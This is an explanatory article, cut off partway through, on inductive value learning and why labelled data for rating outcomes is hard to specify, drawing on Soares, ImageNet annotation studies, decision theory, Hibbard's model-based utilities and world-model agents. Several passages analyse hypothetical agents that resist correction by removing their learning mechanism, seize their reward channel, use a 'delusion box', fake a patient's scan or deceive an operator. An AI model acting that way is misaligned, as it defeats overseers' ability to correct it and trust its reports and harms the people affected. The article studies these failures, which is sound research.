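# Inductive value learning: why labelled training data for ranking outcomes is hard to specify

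## What is inductive value learning, and what does it borrow from image recognition?

Inductive value learning is a proposal for giving an artificial intelligence its goals. Designers supply examples that people have rated as good or bad, rather than writing the goal into the program, and the system infers how to rate new cases. "Inductive" refers to this step from particular cases to a general rule. The proposal belongs to AI safety research, which includes the question of how a machine more capable than its makers could come to pursue what they intended. The usual reference is Soares (2015), *The Value Learning Problem*, a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. MIRI's announcement, *New report*, described it as the last of six reports on the institute's research agenda. In May 2016 MIRI added that an ethics workshop at IJCAI-16, a large AI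 conference, had accepted a revised version.

In AI, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. The proposal concerns advanced agents, which model the world broadly, predict the results of their actions and choose among plans their designers did not foresee. To make these predictions, an agent needs a world model, an internal representation of how the world works. It also needs a way to rank outcomes, usually a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for better. An outcome is whatever the agent's action brings about, but this definition is loose, and Soares asks what "outcome" should mean.

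### Learning from examples

The method that Soares wants to borrow is supervised learning. Someone collects examples, say photographs, and attaches a label to each, say "cat" or "no cat". A training procedure then adjusts a model, usually a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, until its answers fit the labels. In symbols: given n pairs of inputs and labels (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), the procedure looks for a function f that makes the average error small,

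(1/n) · Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where L measures how far the answer f(xᵢ) falls from the label yᵢ.

This expression covers only the photographs in the collection, so a program that memorised every training picture would score perfectly and be useless on new ones. Engineers want generalisation, which means right answers on new pictures. They check for it with a test set, a group of labelled pictures that the training procedure never uses. The test score is a fair forecast of later performance as long as later pictures come from the same range of cases, with about the same frequencies. The range that the training examples come from is called the training distribution. If the pictures later change, for example to night scenes when the collection had only daylight, the test score is no longer a reliable forecast.

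### Why not write the goal down?

Soares imagines a superintelligent machine whose task is to cure cancer. He words the goal with some care, as discovering a process that eliminates cancerous cells from a human body without harming the human. The machine could still pursue this goal by stealing resources, covering the biosphere in robotic laboratories, or kidnapping people for experiments. The programmers wanted none of this, but they did not say so. The machine is useful because it can find plans no human thought of, and that same ability would lead it to these plans.

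Soares argues that a machine this clever might know what its makers meant, but that knowing this would not make it share their goals. Humans have found out that natural selection "intended" sexual pleasure to serve reproduction, yet they do not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent. The designers therefore have to build the machine so that it adopts their purpose.

A better goal might work and still be short enough to write down. Soares's main example is a 2007 suggestion by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that an agent should seek out observations with regularities it does not yet know but can quickly learn, so that its record of past observations becomes more compressible. Discovery does look like compression. Once someone finds the laws of motion, a few equations and some starting values can replace most of a long table of planetary positions. Schmidhuber hoped that curiosity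 and a taste for beauty would also come from pursuing this goal.

An agent that maximises this quantity has an easier way to get it. It can build a device that encrypts highly regular data, such as a million zeros, and sends the agent the result. The agent records a million random-looking digits that it cannot compress. When the device then reveals the key, the agent can compress the whole record to "a million zeros, encrypted with this key". It can repeat this for as long as it has material for more devices, and by Schmidhuber's measure each repetition is a major discovery. Soares makes a similar argument against Bill Hibbard's 2001 plan to reward whatever a trained recogniser classifies as human happiness.

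Soares argues that if programmers forbid encryption devices, the agent will look for the nearest route still open, because the ban does not change what it maximises. He does not think anyone can list all the routes.

The failure of two proposals does not show that every short goal fails. For the general claim, Soares relies on Eliezer Yudkowsky's thesis that human values have many parts, that no simple seed generates them, and that losing one part could destroy most of the value. He assumes this thesis without arguing for it. He also assumes an agent that pushes its goal to the limit, though he mentions in a footnote that a "limited optimization" system might be a promising alternative. If both assumptions are true, writing the goal by hand is close to hopeless, but someone who rejects either one has less reason to want value learning.

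### The cat recogniser and the agent

Nobody can write down a formal test for whether a video contains a cat. Ears, fur and whiskers are relevant, but they are hard to define in terms of pixels, and a cat looks different from behind. Engineers instead wrote a program that learns from labelled pictures, and the trained program recognises cats. Soares calls this a "level of indirection". Specifying a standard of value by hand is also hopeless, but perhaps the designers of an advanced agent could train a program to learn one in the same way.

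He then describes the agent that would use it. The agent takes in a large amount of data and builds a causal model of its universe, which represents what causes what, not just which things occur together. It uses this model to work out the probable outcomes of each action available to it. Some method rates each outcome, and the agent carries out the action that leads to the best one. The agent learns by revising these ratings using labelled data, which it extracts when it makes certain observations or updates its world model in certain ways.

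Suppose the agent is comparing two ways of testing a cancer drug, one on volunteers and one on captives, and at first it rates outcomes by the number of cures. It rates the captive trial higher because that trial doesn't have to wait for consent. Its operators then supply some cases of people used against their will, labelled as very bad. If the learning works, the agent lowers its rating of the captive trial and of many other plans that involve coercion, even though no label mentioned a drug trial. The cat recogniser generalises in the same way from labelled pictures of cats to new ones.

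Soares calls the sketch a simplification and raises a concern about it that has no counterpart in image recognition. An agent that acts on its present ratings might predict that more labelled data would lower the ratings of outcomes it now favours. It would then rate removing its learning mechanism as a good plan. Soares calls for corrigible agents, which do not resist this kind of correction, and says that no complete design for one exists.

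An apparently simpler design uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives a reward, a number delivered along with its observations, and learns to act so as to get more of it. The operator could press a reward button whenever the agent does well, and no one would need to say what an outcome is. Soares rejects this design because the reward is itself one of the agent's percepts, the data that reach its sensors. An agent whose goal is a high number on that channel behaves well as long as good behaviour is the way to get the number. Once it is capable enough to take decisive control of the channel, it no longer needs the operator. This argument is about agents that plan to maximise reward, and it doesn't settle whether every system trained with rewards ends up with reward as its goal. But it explains why Soares insists that ratings must apply to outcomes in the world, which raises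 the two questions that the button would have avoided: "What are outcomes? What format would a value-learning data set come in?"

An agent could also learn from people's behaviour instead of from labels, by inferring the preferences that would explain their choices. This approach is usually called inverse reinforcement learning. The agent has to infer ratings that a person would state directly in inductive value learning.

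### Dewey's formula

The general idea of a value learner is older than Soares's report. LessWrong's *value learning* page, an entry on a discussion forum for rationality and AI, traces it to Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*. Daniel Dewey, too, objected that a reinforcement learner has the goal of maximising expected reward, which is not a human goal. His alternative is an agent that does not know its utility function and keeps a whole pool of candidates, each with a probability. In slightly simplified notation, it gives each available action a the value

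V(a) = Σₕ P₁(h | past, a) · Σᵤ P₂(U | h) · U(h)

and takes the action with the highest value. Here h is a complete interaction history, everything the agent observes and does from its first step to its last. P₁ is the probability of that history given the past so far and the action a, and this is the world model's contribution. U is one candidate utility function, and U(h) the number it gives to the history. P₂(U | h) is the probability that U is the right utility function, given everything that happens in h. *Value learners & wireheading*, a later forum post, has it in plain words: the agent looks through every possible future and weights its utility both by the chance of making it happen and by the beliefs about utility that would hold if it did.

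Suppose there are two candidates in the pool for the earlier example of the two drug trials. Under U₁, only cures count. Under U₂, cures count, but a trial on captives is a disaster. The captive trial yields 100 cures, so U₁ gives it 100 and U₂ gives it, say, −1,000. The volunteer trial yields 60 cures, and both candidates give it 60. Assume that each action leads to one certain history. If P₂ puts 90% on U₁ and 10% on U₂, the captive trial is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, which is less than 60, so the agent asks for volunteers. At 99% and 1%, the captive trial is worth 89, so the agent takes captives. The switch comes when P₂ puts about 96% on U₁. The world model and the candidates are the same throughout, so the agent's choice changes only because P₂ does.

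Labelled data would have to supply P₂, but it cannot do so alone. To turn labels into probabilities, the agent also needs somebody to provide a starting probability for each candidate and a rule for how likely a given label would be if that candidate were the right one. Dewey writes in his abstract that his agents can learn any utility function and act on it, but only if their designers first tell them what would count as evidence for it. If no label touches on consent, U₁ and U₂ fit the labels equally well, and their relative weights stay where the designers first put them, however many labels arrive. This situation, where several rules fit all the data equally well, is called underdetermination.

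Dewey's formula defines an ideal rather than a practical algorithm, since no computer can sum over every possible future. The ideal has lasted, and Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, still assign utilities to whole interaction histories. They ask what to do when some of the agent's hypotheses predict only the first part of a history. The formula's history h also includes the agent's own actions, so the agent may be able to influence the evidence it gets about its values, and labels do not fix this problem. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out when some types of agent have a motive to do this, and gave an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem entirely.

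### How ImageNet came about

If labels are to supply P₂, someone has to make a labelled dataset. The best-known precedent is ImageNet, which *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, describes as one of the great influences on computer vision over the preceding decade. ImageNet is famous largely for a yearly competition that ran from 2010 to 2017. In 2012, a deep neural network by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won by a wide margin.

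*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers built the competition's dataset. They took their categories from WordNet, an English database that groups synonyms into sets and arranges the sets in a hierarchy, so that a whippet is a kind of dog. They chose 1,000 categories, none of which contained another, and typed the names into image search engines. A search engine returns at most about a thousand pictures per query, so the organisers added variants ("whippet dog", "whippet greyhound") and translated the queries into languages such as Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

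The search results were only candidates, so the organisers paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to check them. Each worker saw a batch of pictures and the definition of one category, with a link to Wikipedia, and said whether each picture contained an object in that category. Several workers voted on each picture. The number of votes needed depended on the category, so a few were enough for "cat", while "Burmese cat" might need five. To estimate this number, the organisers had at least ten people vote on an initial sample of pictures from each category. From 2012 on, the dataset had 1,281,167 pictures for training, 50,000 for validation (which competitors could use to check their own progress) and 100,000 for the test. The organisers kept the test labels to themselves, and competitors sent in their answers for scoring.

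Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the test pictures by hand and found five wrong labels, which makes the labels 99.7% correct. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, rechecked all 50,000 validation pictures, using annotators they had trained and suggestions from AI models, and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. No label could have been right for 3.8% of the pictures, because they show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. Estimates vary with the method, and *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), a comparison of earlier corrections, reports one of about 20%. The organisers had split validation and test pictures at random from one pool, so a difference between the two sets can hardly explain the gap between 0.3% and 12%. The gap more probably comes from the question annotators were asked. A worker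 who is shown a horned snake in the sand next to a definition of a horned viper will say that the two match, while an annotator who has just studied all the snake categories together may notice that the snake is another species.

### Five conditions

ImageNet worked, wrong labels and all, and it is fair to ask what made that possible. At least five things did:

1. Every input has the same fixed format.
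2. People can collect the examples beforehand.
3. The label names something visible in the input.
4. New cases resemble the old ones.
5. The classifier does not choose its inputs.

Image recognition relies on a fixed input format, which is so familiar that it is easy to overlook. A digital photograph is a grid of coloured dots, and after resizing, photographs of a whippet and a suspension bridge both become, for example, 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. The difficulty was in the labels. ImageNet allows one label per picture, but a third of the pictures that Volkov and colleagues examined contain objects from several categories. The choice of which object to label usually depended on the search query that had found the picture. Nobody has yet settled how to represent outcomes as inputs, let alone how to label them.

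The organisers could collect examples beforehand because people had already posted the photographs on Flickr and elsewhere. But an advanced agent will compare futures that have not happened, many of them unlike anything that has. Labelling rules are hard to fix in advance even for photographs. Volkov and colleagues expected to do so after carefully studying ImageNet's known problems, but their annotators kept asking questions such as whether a toy gun is a gun, or whether a face in a mirror counts as a face. The team had to revise definitions halfway through and go back over finished work. They conclude that nobody can label at this scale in a single pass. "Harm" is unlikely to be easier to define than "gun" or "face".

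Strangers can label images for small sums because the labels name visible things, so everything they need is on the screen. When Russakovsky and colleagues had workers draw boxes around objects, they had to decide whether a box should include hidden parts, such as the place where a person's legs probably are behind a table. They had the boxes cover only visible parts, because people disagree about things they cannot see. Even so, some ImageNet labels can't be checked from the image alone. One picture labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, a snake that most people could not tell from it. Volkov's team confirmed this only by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist based in Utah. Much of what makes an outcome good or bad is also not visible to a labeller, such as whether people consented or what happened to them a year later.

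For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested whether new cases resemble old ones under close to the best conditions possible. They collected a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set. Later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones, and each point of progress on the old set brought more than a point on the new one. This suggests that the drop did not come from researchers gradually tuning their models to the old test pictures over years of competition, since later models would then have lost the most. The team concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder and that classifiers could not cope with even that small a change.

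The labels in the 2019 test set are now in doubt. Volkov and colleagues took the pictures on which two strong recent models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, give the same answer. On the original validation pictures, with corrected labels, that shared answer is wrong 4.7% of the time. On the 2019 set it conflicts with the label 11.2% of the time, and they attribute the excess to at least 436 wrong labels among the 10,000 pictures. Their estimate assumes that the models are equally reliable on both sets, which Recht's team denied, so some of the 436 may be correct labels on hard pictures. Even so, part of the drop reported in 2019 may have come from the labels, and nobody noticed for years, although this may be the most closely studied dataset in the field.

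The last condition, that the classifier does not choose its inputs, almost always holds for ordinary image recognition. A cat recogniser has no influence on which photograph it gets next. An agent that ranks outcomes and then brings about the top one does have such influence, and it will tend to pick outcomes that are rated too highly. A similar effect appears on a small scale in image recognition when researchers select pictures by how models respond to them. ImageNet-Hard is a collection of 10,980 pictures that classifiers tend to get wrong, and half of them come from ImageNet. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) compares the ImageNet half with the corrected labels and finds that 32% have no correct label, well over twice the share of wrong labels in the whole validation set. These bad labels were collected unintentionally, because the researchers were looking for pictures on which model and label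 disagree, and a wrong label is one of the easiest ways to get a disagreement.

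## What counts as an outcome?

An image classifier receives every photograph as a grid of numbers. Designers who want to train an agent on labelled outcomes need a similarly uniform way to represent outcomes, but people who write about choice have used "outcome" to mean at least six different things.

Suppose an agent running a clinic gives a cancer patient a new drug, and thirty days later she has recovered. Nobody asked for her consent. The drug has damaged her hearing, and the cancer will return in two years. In another version, she is still ill on day 30, and the agent has faked her scan.

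| An outcome as | The recovery in that form | What this form leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| a stream of percepts | the pixels of a clear scan and the text of a nurse's message, as they reach the agent | whether the scan is genuine, and anything no sensor picks up |
| a state of the world at one moment | day 30: no tumour, damaged hearing, patient at home | how she came to get the drug, and the relapse |
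| a whole history of the world | everything that happens, before, during and after the treatment | whether she would have recovered without the drug |
| a set of possible worlds | every complete history in which she recovers | which of these histories is the real one |
| a verbal description | "The patient recovered." | whatever the writer did not mention |
| a state in the agent's world model | tumour = 0, hearing = 0.6, chance of relapse = 0.4 | consent, if the model has no variable for it |

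Only the whole history includes all the facts of the story, and nobody could write one down. (The "interaction history" in Dewey's formula is different, since it records the agent's percepts and actions.) Consent depends on how a state came about, so a description of the state at one moment can miss it, though such a description looks more manageable. On day 30, a clinic that asked its patients and a clinic that did not may differ only in some people's memories and a form in a drawer. An agent that rates only the state on day 30 could therefore do as well by forging the form as by asking.

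### Savage's small worlds

Decision theory has had to face the same choice. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, a book that first came out in 1954, separates states of the world from consequences. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person who decides. An act attaches one consequence to each state, and its value is

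V(act) = Σₛ P(s) · U(consequence of the act in state s)

where P(s) is the probability of state s and U is the utility function.

In Savage's example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl for an omelet and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. If she breaks it into the bowl, the consequence is a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and five ruined eggs if it is rotten. If she breaks it into a saucer first, she gets an omelet either way but has a saucer to wash. Savage also allows consequences to involve money, health, the well-being of others and even the will of God, so his theory can take account of consent as long as someone includes it in the description of the consequences.

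One of Savage's examples of a "world" is the entire past, present and future of the universe. He grants that in principle a larger world does no harm, but he finds this one vague and suspects that nobody could make it precise without losing its generality. People therefore work with what he calls small worlds, which ignore many distinctions.

Savage illustrates a drawback of small worlds with the example of Jones, who is choosing between a sedan, a convertible and a thousand dollars. The convertible is a good choice if Jones gets his long holiday somewhere warm, but a bad one if his family falls ill and he needs the cash. In the larger world, accepting the convertible is therefore an act with uncertain results, and "a convertible" has no fixed value. Savage concludes that a consequence is "an idealization that can perhaps never be well approximated". The value of "the patient recovered" likewise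 depends on how long she stays well and on much else.

Savage also worked out how a small world can mislead. Suppose a doctor has one treatment that works only on slow tumours and another that works only on fast ones, and she thinks the two kinds equally likely. Patients with slow tumours stay well after treatment, which is worth 10. Patients with fast tumours relapse within a year, so their recovery is worth 2, and no recovery is worth 0. The treatment for slow tumours has a value of 0.5 × 10 = 5, and the other has a value of 0.5 × 2 = 1. Now let an observer record only "recovered" and "not recovered". With one fixed value for recovery, the observer can explain the doctor's preferences only by supposing that she thinks slow tumours five times as likely as fast ones, or 83% against 17%. In general, the mistaken probability of an event B is

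Q(B) = P(B) · E(h − g | B) / E(h − g)

where g and h are the worse and the better consequence, and E is the expected value in the larger world. Savage calls this kind of small world a pseudo-microcosm. It satisfies all his postulates, so an observer who checks the choices for consistency finds nothing wrong. A value learner in the observer's place would credit the doctor with a belief she does not hold, and would miss that she cares about lasting recovery.

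Savage thought the risk of being misled was remote, but he admitted that he had no practical test for it. He also could not state rules for choosing a small world, and considered the choice a matter of judgement and experience. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reads him as restricting the whole theory to small worlds, and quotes him as calling its use anywhere else "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous". In his own book, Savage applies those words more narrowly, to the demand that a person decide now on a policy for the rest of life, in every detail. He still held that such complete planning was the proper subject of his theory. On either reading, someone has to divide up the world before the theory can be applied, and the theory includes no method for doing so.

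### Jeffrey's propositions

In *The Logic of Decision*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey replaced the separate categories of acts, states and consequences with a single algebra of propositions, leaving the distinctions between them to be drawn in each application (see the encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*). A proposition is what a sentence states, and philosophers often model it as the set of possible worlds in which the sentence is true. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) defines outcomes this way for value learning. The outcome that the Eiffel Tower stands in Rome, for example, includes every world where it does, however much those worlds otherwise differ.

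A set of worlds can have a value because some of its members are more probable than others. In *Decision*, a chapter that starts from his 1965 book, Jeffrey treats preference as conditional expected utility. For a proposition A and the worlds w in which it is true,

V(A) = Σ P(w | A) · V(w)

Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, points out that values in Jeffrey's decision theory never depend on how the possibilities are divided, while values in Savage's can. Suppose that recovery with consent is worth 100 and recovery without it is worth −200. If 90% of recoveries involve consent, then in Jeffrey's theory "the patient recovers" is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70. Someone who also divides the cases by damage to hearing will still get 70, provided the finer values average to 100 for recovery with consent and −200 for recovery without it.

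People can't label propositions at just any level of detail, because the value of a coarse proposition depends on probabilities that the agent's plan can change. The 70 holds only while nine recoveries in ten involve consent, and a labeller who works in an ordinary hospital takes something like that for granted. If the agent finds a plan under which only half the patients consent, "the patient recovers" is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 = −50. To calculate this, the agent needs the 100 and the −200, which nobody can derive from a single label of 70. Jeffrey's theory is consistent across levels of detail because it assumes that the values at the finest level are already given.

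De Font-Reaulx is more hopeful, because he thinks that people's values explain one another. Suppose flu is worth −100 to someone, and vaccination lowers her risk of it from 20% to 5%. Vaccination is then worth 15 to her, even if nobody has asked her about it. By the same reasoning, he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom. An agent with a good world model could use such inferences to rate outcomes that no one has ever shown an attitude towards, including new kinds of catastrophe, and so would need far fewer labels. But the inferences start from a set of basic values, which the agent has to get at the right level of detail. If the set contains "recovery" where it needed "recovery that she agreed to", every value derived from "recovery" will also leave out her consent.

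### How finely should a format divide outcomes?

John Broome argued in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that finding the right level of detail requires judgements about what it is reasonable to want. In his example, a man called Maurice chooses Rome over a mountaineering trip because mountains frighten him. He chooses staying at home over Rome because sightseeing bores him. But when the choice is between home and the mountains, he chooses the mountains because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences run in a circle, which violates transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C.

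Maurice can reply that staying at home after turning down the mountains is cowardly, while staying at home instead of seeing Rome is not, so they are two different outcomes. That makes four outcomes instead of three, and his preferences are no longer circular. But anyone can escape any charge of inconsistency this way, and if every such division is allowed, transitivity rules out no preferences. Broome therefore proposes to limit these divisions by counting two outcomes as different if and only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice may be a good enough reason to separate Maurice's two evenings at home, but the order in which a travel agent listed the options probably isn't.

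Broome was arguing against moderate Humeanism, the view that rationality requires only that preferences be coherent, whatever they are for. His argument also applies to value learning, because an input format records some differences between outcomes and omits others. If Broome is right, whoever designs the format has to judge which differences it is rational to care about. For example, someone who gives a clinic's records a field for consent but none for the weather has made such a judgement before anyone labels the data, although the agent was supposed to learn what matters from the labels.

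Aronowitz gives an example in which a person's old values survive only in how she divides up her options. Masha grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist who sincerely rejects the dietary laws. When she plans lunch, she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", and she may choose a different meal than if she had asked "spicy or not?". Aronowitz concludes that for creatures with limited memory and computing power, how they divide up possibilities is part of what they value.

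*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* argues, in reply to Broome, that standard decision theory assumes a representation that already captures everything relevant to the agent. On this view, his argument doesn't refute moderate Humeanism, because the dispute is about the representation. This may be enough to defend moderate Humeanism, but the designer of a dataset still has to make the representation.

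Aronowitz mentions a case in which designers can calculate which format to use. They want a robot to escape from hedge mazes quickly, so they reward escape and subtract a little for the time taken. For each way of simplifying the maze, they can work out how well the robot's best plan would do, then subtract a penalty for the computing it requires. A floor plan may be best for this robot, while a robot that trims hedges needs their heights. The reward then determines the format, which adds no values of its own. But designers must already know the reward to use this method, and the purpose of value learning is to find it.

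The best reply to Broome comes from image recognition. Nobody designed the pixel grid specifically for recognising cats. A photo of a cat also records the colour of the sofa and the angle of the light, and a classifier learns during training to ignore them. Designers could likewise record outcomes in far more detail than anyone is likely to need. They could include information about consent without knowing how much it matters, or whether it matters at all, so people with very different values could agree on the format.

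This reply shows that a format need not settle the agent's values in advance, but it doesn't make the format neutral. Extra detail gives the learner more rules to choose from. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a treatment already allow 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different outcomes, so a million labels, each for a different outcome, would still leave more than 48,000 outcomes unlabelled. To fill the gaps, the learner has to assume that some facts matter less than others, or that similar outcomes deserve similar ratings. That is again an assumption about value, now in the learning procedure instead of the format. Someone also has to choose which facts to record. A photograph can include a sofa without the photographer trying to capture it, but a hospital has no record of consent unless someone thought to ask for it.

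### Why not rate percepts?

Percepts come closest to having a ready-made format. They reach the agent in a fixed form, designers can store them, and the agent learns about the patient only through them. This is why a designer might label percepts and ignore the world that produces them.

Soares gives an example against judging outcomes by what the operator observes, which he aims at inverse reinforcement learning. An operator has a friend who must go into hiding. The agent can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous and use the resources it saves to improve the operator's life. In both cases it reports that the friend is safe, and the operator believes it. Abandoning the friend looks better to the operator, because the message is the same and life is more comfortable, but hardly anyone who knew the facts would consider it the better outcome.

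Rating the agent's own percepts instead of the operator's would distinguish the two cases, at least if the agent watches where it leaves the friend, but an agent that wants good percepts can also choose what it perceives. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau formalised this in 2011 with an imaginary "delusion box", which sits between the world and the agent's sensors and lets the agent replace whatever comes in. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and honest work brings 0.5 on average. If p is the probability that the box exists, trying to use it is worth at least p, because a working box delivers a reward of 1 at every step. Honest work is worth at most 0.5p + (1 − p), even if the agent could earn the full reward in a world without a box. Trying to use the box is therefore worth more once p is above two thirds, and the agent can raise p by exploring. Ring and Orseau made similar arguments for agents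 that seek a fixed goal in their observations and for agents rewarded for predicting their observations correctly.

### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

Bill Hibbard, whose earlier plan to reward recognised smiles drew criticism from Soares, proposed a solution in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012). He begins with the example of his dogs. He can't see them, but he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen, and he is content because he believes they are happy. He rates his mental picture of the dogs, and his observations matter because they keep that picture accurate. A film on television does not change the picture, because he knows that films are make-believe.

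His agent does this in two steps. First it looks for the model q that best explains its interaction history h, by maximising

P(h | q) · ρ(q)

where P(h | q) is the probability that the model would produce this history, and ρ(q) is a starting probability that favours shorter models. Then it rates the history through that model:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

Here z is one possible history of the model's internal states, which represent unobserved parts of the world, and u_q is a utility function that can depend on these states.

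In the clinic example, u_q is 1 if the patient is well and 0 if she is not. After a genuine clear scan, the model may assign her a 95% chance of being well, so the utility is 0.95. If the agent faked the scan, that action is part of h. An accurate model then doesn't treat the clear scan as evidence that she is well, so if her chance of being well was 20% before, the utility is still 0.2. This is why Hibbard insists that utility must depend on the agent's actions as well as its observations.

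Hibbard supports the proposal with two toy worlds. In one of them, a variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a random one. The agent scores 1 whenever it has correctly guessed the next value, and it has a delusion box that can overwrite what it sees. While it watches the variable, it is always right on three steps out of four and right half the time on the other, so it averages 0.875. If it keeps the box on, it can only guess, and averages 0.5. In the other world, the agent has to match a variable that it never observes directly, and again it does not use the box. Hibbard explains that such an agent scores well only if its estimates of the world are accurate, so it has a reason to keep observing.

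Hibbard himself says that his two examples are not a proof about agents in general. He also notes that in a perfectly predictable world, an agent that had learned the right model would gain nothing from further observation. His toy agents can only guess at the variable that counts, whereas a doctor can change a patient's health. For agents that can change the variable, the faked scan offers a simpler argument, since tampering with percepts does not raise the agent's estimate of the variable it is trying to improve. This holds only if the agent's model represents the tampering correctly, because otherwise the agent would count a faked scan as a cure.

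Hibbard's solution requires a new assumption. The agent learns its model after the designers have written the utility function, so they have to describe what they care about and assume that the description will fit something in the model. "John Smith is healthy" is useless if nothing in the model corresponds to John Smith, or if several things do. The fit can also fail later, when the model changes. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) abandons describing human values by rules and proposes that agents learn them statistically. It also adds the rater to the utility function, so that the function evaluates an outcome at one time from the point of view of people at another. This was meant to stop an agent from corrupting the human judgements that produce its rewards.

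### What built systems rate

Engineers have since built agents that plan or practise inside a learned model. Dreamer is a well-known family of these agents. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner et al., 2025) describes its third version, which plays video games and controls simulated robots. A neural network compresses each image into a code, and another part of the system combines the code with a memory of earlier steps to form the model's state. The system learns to predict the next code from the current state and the chosen action. It also learns to reconstruct the image and to predict the reward the game gives at each step.

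Dreamer then trains on sequences that it generates with this model. One network, the critic, learns to predict how much reward will follow a state, with later rewards counting for less. Another, the actor, learns to choose actions that lead to high total reward. An outcome here is a state in the agent's internal representation, and its rating is a forecast of reward. This resembles Hibbard's design, except that the critic learns to predict a reward signal that comes from outside, together with the percepts. If faked scans earned reward during training, the critic would learn to give high ratings to the states that go with them, so rating internal states is not enough to make an agent care about the world.

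Dreamer 4, described in Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap's *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), comes nearer to Soares's sketch. It learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recordings of people playing, without practising in the game itself. One part of the network learns from the recordings to predict the reward for a task, and the agent then practises inside its model of the game, using those predictions as its reward. So there are examples with a known result, a learned rating, and an agent that pursues outcomes with high ratings. The labels were easy to specify, however, because whether a player has a diamond is a plain fact of the game.

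V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, works without ratings. Mido Assran and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip, and the network had to predict the code of the hidden parts, not their pixels. Then they froze the encoder and used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to train a second network, which predicts how the code will change when a robot arm moves. To give the robot a task, a person shows it a picture of the desired result. For each sequence of actions it considers, the system computes

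distance = Σᵢ | predicted codeᵢ − goal codeᵢ |

and it chooses the sequence with the smallest distance. It carries out the first action, looks again and repeats the calculation. Nobody trains a scorer, because the score is only this sum. With this method, robot arms in two laboratories picked up objects and put them down elsewhere, although the training data came from neither laboratory.

When the task is to move a cup, a picture of the result describes the outcome well. In the clinic, the operators could show the system a photograph of the patient at home, looking well, but the photograph would not show whether she can hear or whether anyone had asked her.

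## What would a value-learning dataset contain?

A photograph of a patient at home shows too little to tell a good treatment from a bad one. A dataset for value learning would have to supply the missing facts in every record, meaning a single example with everything attached to it. An ImageNet record has two fields, the picture and its category. A record about an outcome needs at least seven, as in this invented one from the clinic:

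| Field | Entry (invented) | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The patient got a new drug, and on day 30 she had no tumour. | There is no standard form for this entry. |
| Level of detail | tumour, hearing, consent, cost | Whoever chose these four items has already judged what matters. |
| Time span | first appointment to day 30 | The relapse comes two years later. |
| Alternative | The agent asks her, she declines, and she gets the standard drug. | This never happened. |
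| Judge | a nurse from another hospital | The patient might judge differently. |
| Judge's information | a two-page summary of the file | The summary lacks whatever the file lacks. |
| Label | The alternative is better. | The label gives no reason. |

A hospital could easily fill in the judge and the label. It could also choose an arbitrary time span, but if it stops at day 30, the relapse doesn't count. The other four entries are harder. Nobody has a rule for when the description of an outcome is complete, how many facts it should list, or how much a judge must know before her answer is worth recording. For the alternative, someone has to guess what the patient would have said and how well the standard drug would have worked. Comparing two real patients would avoid the guess, but they would differ in other ways too.

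The judge's information matters because people rate outcomes based on what they believe about them. De Font-Reaulx imagines a person who values smoking only because he wrongly thinks it hardly affects his health, and asks whether an AI should help him smoke. He leaves the question open, but the designers of a dataset have to decide whether to record the label a judge gave or the one she would have given if she had known the facts.

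Soares gives one example in which the fields are easy to fill. Programmers who want diamond use an atomic model of physics and label each training outcome, an arrangement of atoms, with the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. These labels require no human judgment, but programmers who can calculate them have little need for value learning. For human happiness and suffering, Soares mentions only "real-world cases" with high and low ratings, and gives no format.

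### Ranked sentences

The easiest format is to describe outcomes in words. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) does this in ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples in five parts, which it presents as an approach to value learning. The part on utilitarianism comes closest to a set of rated outcomes. Workers on Mechanical Turk wrote sets of short scenes and ranked the scenes in each set by how pleasant they would be for the person in them. One pair compares biting into a sour apple with biting into a capsule of laundry detergent. Another compares learning of a cancer on a birthday with learning of it on a wedding day. Seven other workers then ranked the scenes again, and the team kept a set only if a majority agreed with every comparison in it, which left about 23,000 pairs.

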